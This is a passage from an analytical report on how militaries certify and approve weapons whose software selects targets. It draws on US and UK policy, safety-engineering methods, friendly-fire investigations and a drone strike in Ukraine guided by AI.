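- training, procedures and controls that operators can understand
- a legal review

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. That is close to a wrong engagement, so American officials have to consider the question a platform certificate leaves out.

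The senior reviews do not apply to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. If software finds a truck, labels it and proposes it as a target, and an operator presses a button to accept, the weapon can count as semi-autonomous. The testing requirements still apply, but the three officials need not sign. The exemption therefore relies heavily on the operator's decision to accept, and evidence is needed to show whether operators really exercise judgement when they press the button. Some supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles, are also exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

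Even for weapons that go through the full process, the directive sets no acceptable rate of unintended engagements. Three people decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the Pentagon doesn't routinely publish their decisions.

The 2023 text may also be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a separate effort in Congress.

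The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the memorandum could lead to a major policy change, and the memorandum's text would support a change in either direction. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption, but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this is stricter than the standard most safety cases are written to meet, since a safety case usually makes no claim beyond the stated conditions. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and to correct it as needed. This is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because a weapon may be corrected only after its first wrong attack.

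### JSP 936 and the American tenets

Britain's nearest counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from stock control to weapons. Project teams must assess the ethical risks throughout a system's life, against principles that include human responsibility, understanding and reliability. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer for responsible AI, and the most serious risks go to someone more senior.

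JSP 936 makes somebody responsible for the quality of a model and its training data, which the airworthiness rules do not. It supplements the existing safety and legal processes, but it does not set a score that target-recognition software has to reach. A team that followed it carefully could therefore still have to argue from scratch about how many mistaken identifications are too many.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some evidence of how closely American project teams follow such policies. It describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned 10 officials about 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, and three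 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorized posts.

The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a memo, which has less force than a directive. Still, three officials could not say whether anyone would monitor how their system behaved after fielding, which is when the safety case for a targeting function most needs new evidence.

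### Crews, commanders and targeting staff

Training authorities approve operators by testing whether they know the equipment and their orders, and by using exercises to see how they behave when a situation is unclear. Rules of engagement are orders about when the military may use force, and governments often make them stricter than the law requires. In the targeting procedure, staff propose a target, check the intelligence, estimate the harm to civilians, take legal advice and match a weapon to the target before a commander approves the attack.

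Of the approvers in the table, only commanders and targeting staff know what is happening on the day the weapon is used, but they are far removed from the laboratory testing of its software.

American targeting doctrine is changing too. An unpublished revision from April 2026, reviewed by Bloomberg, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the revision is describing the future and the official current practice. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use.

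### "Safe to operate itself safely"

The most direct argument that these approvals leave a gap comes from Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy warrant officer and weapon engineer, and his co-authors. The Navy funds his doctoral research at Cranfield University. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2024) starts from two phrases in British safety management. Equipment must be "safe to operate", and people must be able to "operate safely".

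Different organisations are responsible for the two halves of safety, the equipment and its operation. For a warship, the platform and equipment authorities defend the safety case and obtain certification from the Naval Authority. Training authorities make sure the crew is competent, and the commanding officer brings the two halves together. Similarly, on British roads, one test covers the car and another covers the driver. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a handgun. Certificates cover the gun's design, calibration and maintenance, while the soldier's training covers when to pull the trigger. If software inside the gun decides when to fire, that decision becomes part of the equipment, and the two halves overlap.

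Neither authority is well placed to judge the overlap. In an example from the 2024 paper, an AI system on a ship works out that the engineers in a burning compartment can neither put out the fire nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and floods it with gas, which kills them and saves the ship. Equipment inspectors could confirm that the valves closed and the gas flowed, but they have no standard for judging the decision. A board of experienced officers could question a human chief engineer about the same decision, but they have no way to examine a model trained on millions of examples.

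Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third finding, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". It would apply only when the system is in a highly autonomous state, because they think operators should be able to turn autonomy up and down. Ordinary certification would continue for the rest of the machine, as would training for the people around it. Assessors would work through eight layers, each of which the right-hand column of the table applies to a drone that selects its own targets.

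| Layer | What assessors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −2: Computation | Identify and check individual computations where reasonably practicable | The step that turns an image into the label "tank" |
| −1: Architecture | Define the structure and check ordinary hardware and software by established methods | The computer that runs the recognition model |
| 0: Platform | Set the system's boundaries and the requirements for people who interact with it | The aircraft, its weapons and its ground station |
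| 1: System of systems | Identify everything else it may interact with, intended or not | Friendly vehicles, other drones, the headquarters network |
| 2: Operating environment | Define the environment and feed live data from it back into training | A snow-covered valley with farms |
| 2a: Data | Validate the training data and the simulated training environment | Whether the pictures labelled "tank" show tanks |
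| 3: Deployment | Monitor live operations and update the assurance | Recordings of each attack |
| 4: Real-world impact | Evaluate social, political and economic effects | Life in the villages under the flight path |

Some layers can contribute much more than others. The lowest layer has to be assessed only "where reasonably practicable", and a complex system performs billions of computations, so assessors can leave most of that layer unexamined. Spayne and colleagues put most of their hope in the training data and in monitoring the system in operation. They accept that nobody can fully assure how a system will respond to a situation it has not met before, and they expect trust to grow through repeated good performance.

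Under their system of accreditation, a new system would receive only interim accreditation, for a specific environment. Full accreditation would follow extensive use with consistent, documented results, and the authority could withdraw it at any time. This is roughly how a navy treats a junior officer, and it reflects the limits of what anyone can know at the start. But for a weapon, "extensive use" means attacks. The people near the first targets would bear the risk while the authority gathered its evidence, and "consistent safe performance" means little unless someone finds out afterwards what each attack hit. Layer 2 also requires training the system on new data from the field, so the system in service may no longer be the one that earned accreditation.

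The proposal is at an early stage. It rests on a literature review and on interviews with defence and industry staff, 20 of them in the first round. Most participants confused automated systems with autonomous ones. In 2024, Spayne and colleagues called their assurance model hypothetical and were still validating it through further interviews with duty holders, commanding officers, AI developers and others. Interviews can show whether practitioners find the scheme sensible and whether anyone would be willing to run it. To learn whether weapons with the new accreditation would attack fewer wrong targets than weapons without it, an authority would have to apply the scheme to real weapons and see how they performed.

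The 2024 paper makes the scheme look simpler than it is by defining a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can learn to find, discriminate between and engage targets in compliance with humanitarian law. An assessor needs to establish compliance, so it should not be part of the definition. The 2025 article appeared online in October 2024, a month before JSP 936, so its criticism of British practice predates the ministry's main policy on AI. JSP 936 addresses part of that criticism by making people responsible for data and models, but no single authority has to find that the weapon's own decision to fire is good enough.

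According to the paper, some systems will probably never qualify, and buying autonomous systems by default is not viable for now. A project team should first ask whether the job needs autonomy at all.

### Do commanders and lawyers already cover it?

A commander or a military lawyer could answer that there is no gap. Armed forces have never certified a soldier's individual decisions. They govern them through orders, rules of engagement, legal advice and discipline, and they could do the same for software. Certifying the decision to fire might even do harm, if it let a commander who had attacked a hospital blame the authority that issued the certificate.

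Hepworth and colleagues support a version of this reply. They argue that "meaningful human control" suits machines that people direct closely, and that with more capable machines the human role becomes command. Many Western forces already use mission command, in which a leader sets the intent, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. For example, a captain who sends a platoon to clear a village doesn't approve each shot.

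The analogy is a good one, but the captain has evidence of the platoon's competence that nobody has an established way of producing for software. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite, trust depends on competence in the context of an assigned task. The captain can judge the platoon's competence by its training, its record and months of working together, and other people produced much of that evidence. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

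### One pickup truck

Suppose fighters are using a farmer's pickup truck to carry mortar shells. Under Additional Protocol I, a civilian vehicle can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". At noon, a commander sends an autonomous drone to attack pickups carrying ammunition within a five-kilometre square over the next two hours. At 12:50, the fighters unload the shells and leave. At 1:10, the farmer is driving his children home in the same truck when the drone finds it on the road.

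The truck is no longer a lawful target, and the protocol requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. However, it is unclear to whom this would become apparent.

The type certificate and the weapons clearance show that the drone can fly there and release its missile. The safety board has established that the missile will not explode early. It may also have established that an order to abort will get through, but not that anyone will have a reason to send one. The lawyers concluded, possibly years ago, that commanders could use this drone lawfully. They may have added a condition about civilian traffic, which the commander considered at noon.

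The operator had learned how to set the square and the two-hour limit, and set both correctly. Anews notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, when or where. The targeting staff had good intelligence that fighters were moving shells in local pickups, and it stayed accurate for another fifty minutes. A legal adviser agreed with the staff. In Britain, the project team had also assessed the risk of mistaken identity under JSP 936, and someone senior had accepted that risk.

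All these people may have done their jobs well, but none of them is looking at the truck. A crewed aircraft would need the same approvals, but its pilot or sensor operator might see the children climb in. Crews also make terrible mistakes, and from several thousand metres they might see nothing. With a crew, though, the armed forces have selected, trained and tested people for that moment.

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to covering this case. The officials who sign before fielding could ask how the drone tells a loaded pickup from an empty one, and what it does when it can't tell. The directive also requires the drone to break off or seek the operator's input, but only when it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. Here, the truck is inside the square and the two hours have not run out. The drone will hold back only if its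 software detects that the ammunition has gone, or that it cannot tell whether the truck is loaded.

Defenders of the existing approvals rightly point out that people already fire cruise missiles at buildings an hour's flight away, and that families can walk in during that hour. Targeting staff have at least examined the particular building, though, while nobody may have examined the particular truck. Defenders are also right that the commander could choose a shorter period, a smaller area or a different kind of target. A warship or an air-defence radar that was a lawful target at noon is very likely to be one at a quarter past one, and for such targets the existing approvals may cover most of what they need to.

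For pickup trucks, someone has to show that the software can detect the change. In the United States, the three officials who sign off on a weapon before it is fielded are nominally responsible for this, unless the weapon is exempt. British rules divide the responsibility among the project's senior owner, the duty holder and the commander, and each of them can reasonably believe that one of the others has done it.

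## How can a system that works as designed attack the wrong target?

Much of the evidence behind a platform clearance comes from asking what happens when a part breaks. A standard tool for this is the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s while studying how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top, such as "bomb released without a command", then works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

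Suppose each of the two electrical signals in the earlier bomb-release example appears by mistake on one flight in 10,000. If the faults are independent, both will appear together on only one flight in 100 million, which is why designers like to have two signals.

The second signal adds no protection when a targeting computer mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because both signals follow from the same identification. If the computer makes that mistake once in 1,000 attacks, bombs will fall on wrong targets at that rate, however good the wiring is. The tree for "bomb released without a command" doesn't include this event, because there was a command.

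An analyst can draw another fault tree, with "bomb released at the wrong target" at the top and "computer misidentifies the target" underneath. But the calculation needs a probability for each branch, and the rate of misidentification varies with the surroundings far more than the rate of wiring faults does.

### Whose intention makes it a mishap?

American military safety engineers work to the standard MIL-STD-882. Revision E defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, or in damage to equipment, property or the environment. Revision E first appeared in 2012, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the amended text to 27 September 2023. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882*, a standards seller's catalogue entry, listed that version as current in April 2024.

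The standard covers more than broken parts. It defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, as quoted in an industry briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association. A tendency to confuse buses with troop carriers fits that definition. The standard also warns engineers against relying on failure probabilities for software. Instead, they are to grade software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware, and check it more rigorously the more control it has.

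The word "unintentional" is hard to apply to an attack on the wrong target. It clearly fits a bomb that falls off its rack, because nobody wanted it to fall, but in an attack on the wrong target a person or a system selected the target and fired. Software has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so if the test were the software's own intentions, every death it caused would be unintentional, and a flawless strike on an enemy tank would count as a mishap. The designers' intentions are also a poor test. The designers meant the software to attack whatever met its criteria, so the victims of a mistake in those criteria would count as intended.

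The commander's intention is a better candidate, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already uses it, together with the operator's, to define an unintended engagement. But a commander who lets the system select targets intends to attack a kind of target, not a particular one. If the order is to attack pickups carrying ammunition and the drone kills a farmer driving an empty one, his death is unintentional. If the order is to attack every pickup in the area, his death is arguably intentional as well as unlawful, so a safety engineer could leave it out of the analysis. This is a good reason to count unlawful attacks as wrong engagements whatever the commander intended, and to record the intended targets before the attack, since people may otherwise disagree afterwards about whether there was a mishap.

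The standard's definition of a mishap covers harm from planned events explicitly only for the environment. It counts pollution from a planned event as a mishap but has no matching sentence about people killed by a planned attack.

Friendly fire avoids most of this difficulty, because no commander wants to shoot down friendly aircraft. It also tends to leave wreckage, recordings and witnesses with a force that wants an explanation. The three cases below are therefore unusually well investigated, whereas a mistaken attack on civilians in enemy territory may leave far less evidence. In all three cases, people also took part in the decision to fire.

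### The Black Hawks, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies were keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect the Kurds. The helicopters carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The fullest public account is GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which Congress's auditors reviewed the Air Force's investigation.

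The F-15 pilots' job was to search the zone before other aircraft entered it, and they didn't know that the Black Hawks were already there. They found two slow radar contacts and could not identify them electronically. They twice reported unknown contacts to the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controls other aircraft. The crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the zone but did not mention them.

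Each pilot then made a single pass. The leader looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds and took them for Iraqi Hinds. The wingman looked for two or three seconds, could not identify them, and didn't say so when the leader asked. Each pilot fired one missile. The helicopter crews had heard none of the conversation, because their radios were on another frequency.

Most of the equipment worked. The fighters' radars found the helicopters and both missiles hit. The AWACS received friendly identification signals from the Black Hawks continuously from about four minutes to about two minutes before the shootdown. After that, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

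One piece of equipment, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, may have failed, and nobody has established why. Military aircraft use IFF to send a coded radio challenge and receive a coded reply. The Air Force's investigating board found that the Black Hawks were using the wrong code for the area in one of the IFF modes, and its president blamed the missing reply on that. GAO agreed with a later Air Force analysis that the F-15s should still have received a reply, given the settings the lead pilot described.

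The evidence about the encrypted mode is harder to explain. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a friendly reply in that mode. Nine days later, he told the board that it had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly. Tests after the shootdown found nothing wrong with his set, but the wingman's could not display encrypted replies from the test equipment. The evidence therefore does not establish that every part met its specification. But the pilots' fallback for a missing reply was a visual check, which they carried out at speeds and distances that made the markings hard to see.

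No certificate for the F-15 or its missiles could have caught the problem that led to the Black Hawk shootdown. The best chance to catch it was when the operation's plans were being approved. The daily flight schedule listed the Black Hawks' times only as "as required" because their missions were hard to predict, so even a fighter pilot who read it carefully couldn't learn when they would be flying. Anyone reviewing the plan could have asked how the fighter pilots would find out. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders began corrective measures, including adding the helicopters' flight times to the schedule, equipping the helicopters with radios that could reach the fighters, and painting white stripes on the rotor blades.

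The approval of pilots' training was another chance to prevent the attack, because both pilots said they hadn't recognised the difference between a Black Hawk with fuel tanks on its wings and a Hind with weapons on its wings. Discipline also mattered. Pilots were supposed to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who could stop it, but these two did not. The officer knew about the interception but later testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly.

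An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 separate mistakes. Before that day, the operation had flown over 50,000 hours without a major accident. That record is good evidence about engines and airframes, but weaker evidence that fighter pilots will recognise an unexpected friendly helicopter, since it doesn't show how often they had met one.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system with a radar, control computers and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to destroy ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

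The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not answer an IFF challenge. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The computer had applied its criteria correctly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had. The Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The crew also complied with the rules of engagement, which the board judged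 too weak to protect friendly aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence.

Of the incidents, this one comes closest, on the Patriot side, to a system that worked as designed and attacked the wrong target. However, the board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit might not have shown it. The battery had no codes loaded for the unencrypted mode that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw less of the surrounding air traffic.

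The faulty part was aboard the aircraft that the missile hit, so an analysis of the Patriot's parts would not have included it. An analysis of the Tornado might have included it but rated its failure as minor, because the aircraft flies normally without IFF.

Stricter conditions on two approvals could have helped. British officials approving the Tornado's IFF installation could have required a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, as the head of Strike Command recommended after the accident. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the losses for the Army. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests before the war had shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles, and that neither software upgrades nor crew training had fully fixed the problem. The American officials who accepted those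 upgrades could have made a fix, or a restriction on use, a condition of their approval.

After the Tornado loss, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired, but this precaution contributed to the second loss. Hawley (2017) gives his own account of 2 April in *Patriot Wars*. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at the track without further command, and one did. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

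On this account, the launcher did what its designers intended when it became ready, and so did the seeker when it found an aircraft in front of it. The radar's false track is harder to classify. Interference could have produced it without any part breaking, but a radar that reports a missile where there is none has not worked properly.

Hawley thought the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that official investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures in the F/A-18 incident, although the published summary didn't explain how. Design alone therefore can't explain that incident.

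The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that eight or nine of those engagements succeeded. It compared the loss of two aircraft with the some 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew. Hawley points out that American Patriot units opened fire 11 times, and that the target was friendly in two of them, or 18 per cent. A commander deciding whether to let the system fire needs the rate per engagement more than the rate per sortie.

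The Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It also criticised the largely automatic way in which crews operated Patriot, which it thought suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by over 4,000 to one.

Hawley traces the mismatch to the 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The logic was reasonable for Safeguard because few friendly aircraft fly that high and people would accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates in much more crowded airspace.

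### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jet was one of several returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman after a mission against Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an incoming missile and launched two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles. A second jet narrowly escaped, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Both crew members of the downed jet ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

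The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" for a possible friendly-fire situation. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders realized what was about to happen too late for the call to help.

The missile that hit the jet worked as designed, and so did the ejection seats. But Air Force Times's account of the Navy's 152-page investigation also describes "a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment", so this case is weaker evidence than the Tornado's for harm without faults. The Navy's summary, carried by SeaWaves, lists a lack of integrated training among the causes. That makes the approval of crews the most obvious place to have caught the problem. A cruiser's crew can pass every test of its own equipment without having practised enough with the carrier's aircraft, so the officials who declare a group ready to deploy could ask for evidence that the ship's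 crew and the aircrews have practised together.

The Tornado and both F/A-18s were returning to base. Returning aircraft can be hard to tell from enemy missiles because they fly towards the same ships and airfields, often while descending. For this reason, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors after the Patriot losses. A corridor lets the defender use an aircraft's position as a clue to its identity when electronic identification doesn't help.

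### Analysing a single command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that starts from commands instead of broken parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based it on the idea that accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as the death of a civilian, and the hazards that could lead to them.
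2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which giving it, not giving it, mistiming it or continuing it for the wrong length of time would be dangerous.
4. Work out why that might happen.

In the last step, a broken part is one possible cause. Another is that whoever gives the command misunderstands the situation, perhaps because information arrived late or not at all.

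The table applies the third step to the command "release weapon". The example is again the drone hunting for pickups that carry mortar shells, but this time the fighters are bombarding a friendly platoon. The time limits are invented.

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The drone attacks a pickup loaded with melons | The drone must not release a missile unless it has identified ammunition on that particular truck |
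| Not given when needed | The drone finds the right truck but circles, unsure, while shells fall on the platoon | If the drone has tracked a suspected target for 60 seconds without releasing, it must alert the operator, who can turn to another weapon |
| Given too late | The fighters unload the shells, the farmer drives off with his children, and the drone then fires | The drone must cancel the release if it has not confirmed the load within the last ten seconds |
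| Continued too long | The first missile destroys the truck, and the drone fires another as neighbours run to help | Each permission covers one missile, and the drone must identify a target afresh before any further release |

Each of these examples can happen without a fault. In the "too late" row, the original identification was correct, so a test that counted how many photographs of loaded trucks the drone identified correctly would not reveal the problem.

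The requirements also conflict. A shorter time limit for confirming the load protects the farmer but makes it more likely that the drone will hold fire while the platoon takes casualties. Patriot faced a similar conflict after the F/A-18 loss, when the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that approval, and that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. It greatly reduced the danger of a release that should not happen but made it more likely that units would not fire when they needed to, though by luck no more Iraqi missiles came.

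STPA could also have exposed the danger in the order to bring launchers to ready. An analyst would have had to list it among the commands that can cause a launch, because in automatic mode it had the same effect as "fire" whenever there was a track to shoot at. It would be sensible to require that readying a launcher never fires it without a separate command, or at least that the console warns the officer what will happen. But commanders changed the procedure during a war, so an earlier analysis would have helped only if someone had repeated it after the change.

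The fourth step fits all three incidents fairly well. The F-15 pilots believed no friendly helicopters were in the area, the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, and the cruiser's crew made much the same mistake. In each case, an engineer would look for the information that could have corrected the belief and ask why it didn't arrive in time. In the Black Hawk case, that information was on the AWACS screens for several minutes.

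Leveson describes an early use of the method on the American missile defence system, where analysts looked for ways an interceptor might launch inadvertently. She reports that they found enough to delay deployment and testing by about six months, and that in many of these scenarios every component operated exactly as intended. The example closely matches the problem here, but it deserves some caution because she is describing her own method.

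STPA can identify the requirement that a drone recognise ammunition on the truck, but it doesn't show that the drone can meet it. The sensors may not be able to do so from 3,000 metres with a tarpaulin over the load. STPA also doesn't produce a rate of wrong engagements, which an official weighing the risk will want, and it depends on analysts thinking of the melons, the neighbours and the tarpaulin. Fault trees are still the better tool for showing that two release signals won't appear by accident, and a safety case can use both methods.

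### An idea from the car industry

Carmakers met a similar problem when cars began to brake and steer by themselves. Their main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. But a car with no malfunction can brake hard on an empty motorway because its radar picks up a metal bridge. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, to cover such cases.

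ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the intended function is inadequate. The specification may be incomplete, or the sensors and software may perform too poorly in some conditions. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as a bridge just beyond a rise in the road. They then try to reduce the known dangerous situations and test widely to find unknown ones.

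The Tornado fits this scheme well. The weakness was in the specification, whose criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the triggering condition was a friendly aircraft descending towards the battery without answering IFF. For the F/A-18, interference exposed a limit in the radar's performance. Software trained on examples to recognise targets can have weaknesses that nobody specified, which makes finding triggering conditions both more important and harder.

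A weapons project could use this vocabulary with little change, but it would also need to account for an enemy who creates triggering conditions on purpose. A bridge might confuse a car's radar, but only by accident. An opponent who learns that a drone ignores trucks with children on board, or attacks anything with a certain outline, can reproduce that condition for as long as it works.

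## What risks does autonomy add?

People took part in the decisions to fire on the Black Hawks, the Tornado and the two F/A-18s, so those cases cannot show what changes when software selects the target alone. The best-documented case in which software did so comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026, Russian forces launched about six small fixed-wing drones at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

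*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) is a New York Times investigation of the strike. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code showing what it had learned to attack. They concluded that operators had chosen a petrol station and that the software had picked the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

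These officials belong to one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of the investigation, also notes that the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence that the drones flew without a pilot is fairly strong, but there is weaker evidence about what that drone was aiming at when it hit the wall.

The strike is also poor evidence that the drone misidentified its target. Bad flying seems to have been the immediate cause of the deaths, and people had already chosen a civilian site to attack. Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed at pumps and propane tanks in these trials, so a drone that recognised its targets perfectly would still have attacked a petrol station.

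With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a human operator chooses a target and marks it on a screen, and the software steers the drone for the last part of the flight (terminal or last-mile guidance). According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, a drone of this sort and one that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in the software and in whether a person made the final decision. An inspector who checked only the wings, engine and wiring could not tell them apart.

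### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Most recognition software now learns from thousands of pictures that people have labelled. A training program adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the software's labels match the ones people gave. Because nobody specifies what a truck looks like, the settings may capture its shape, but they may also capture anything else the truck pictures had in common, such as summer light or a view from directly above. Some of those shared features disappear over a snowy village, at a low angle or through a thermal camera. The software usually still produces a label, and it may give a wrong label a high confidence score.

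Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes a test in a 3D simulator. An algorithm labelled a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine, each in one normal pose and three unusual ones, and misidentified vehicles in the unusual poses. The essay points out that a bus on its side is rare on a road but typical of a battlefield. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how often current systems fail. But they can still fail in the same way, and small drones run small models, which are generally less capable.

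The most detailed public source of field evidence is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It found that target recognition works well in controlled environments but less well in war. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary cameras and infrared sensors, and dense towns confuse even good software and trained operators. Drones recognised targets from up to 2 kilometres away in the best conditions but from about 1 kilometre on average in combat. Those figures come from people who build and use the equipment, and they measure range, not how often the software was wrong.

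A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly with vehicles on uneven ground. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Zaporizhzhia drone as "trained in virtual reality". If so, it was trained at least partly on simulated scenes, and nobody outside the project knows how closely those resembled a Ukrainian street.

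Ukraine ran its first large trial of terminal guidance against moving ground targets in September 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed with two hits in three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed and received a recommendation for purchase. The target was a lightly armoured vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*.

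The drone test was a sensible test of steering. Its pass mark counted hits on the right vehicle, but the published rules include no vehicle that the drone was supposed to leave alone, so software that would lock on to any wheeled vehicle could have passed.

Airworthiness engineers would struggle to close this gap with their usual methods. Under a standard like DO-178C, which governs Protector's flight software, they trace each written requirement to the code that meets it. In learned recognition, no line of code defines a truck, and much of the specification is in the training pictures. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) argues more generally that software whose behaviour depends on data fits badly into conventional certification. She found that military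 efforts to adapt the rules lagged behind civil ones, and listed target identification among the things that civil rules don't have to consider.

### Deception

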